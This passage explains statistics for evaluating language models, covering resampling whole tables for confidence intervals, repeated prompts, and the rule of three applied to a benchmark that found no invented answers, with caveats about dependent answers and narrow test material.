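Resampling whole tables is a simple way to allow for the similarity. A program draws 150 tables at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers about each one, and recalculates the difference. It repeats the whole process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Tighidet and colleagues resampled whole documents in this way.

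Repeating a prompt reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers on its average score. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Even unlimited repeats in that example can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance.

### When the count is zero

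Suppose that the model never added a thirteenth row when it repeated the 150 true tables. That doesn't mean it never would. If the true rate of added rows is r, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r, so

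r ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 150 tables, the upper limit is 3/150, or 2%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications, and apply it to samples of more than 30.

VeyraBench found 0 inventions in 5,760 answers, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.05%, or about 1 in 1,900, for the invention rate. This limit assumes that the answers are independent, but Eliav obtained them from only about 120 different questions, 20 for each document length.

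If all the answers to one question count as a single observation, the limit is 3/120, or 2.5%. The right figure lies somewhere between the two limits, but it can't be determined from the data because ρ can't be estimated when every answer has the same result. If ρ were 0.5, the answers would be equivalent to about 235 independent ones and the limit would be 1.3%.

These limits also describe an average over five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only the 80 questions at the four shorter lengths, so the cautious limit for that model alone is about 3.8%. All the questions concern one computer-generated book, so none of the limits applies to leases or emails.
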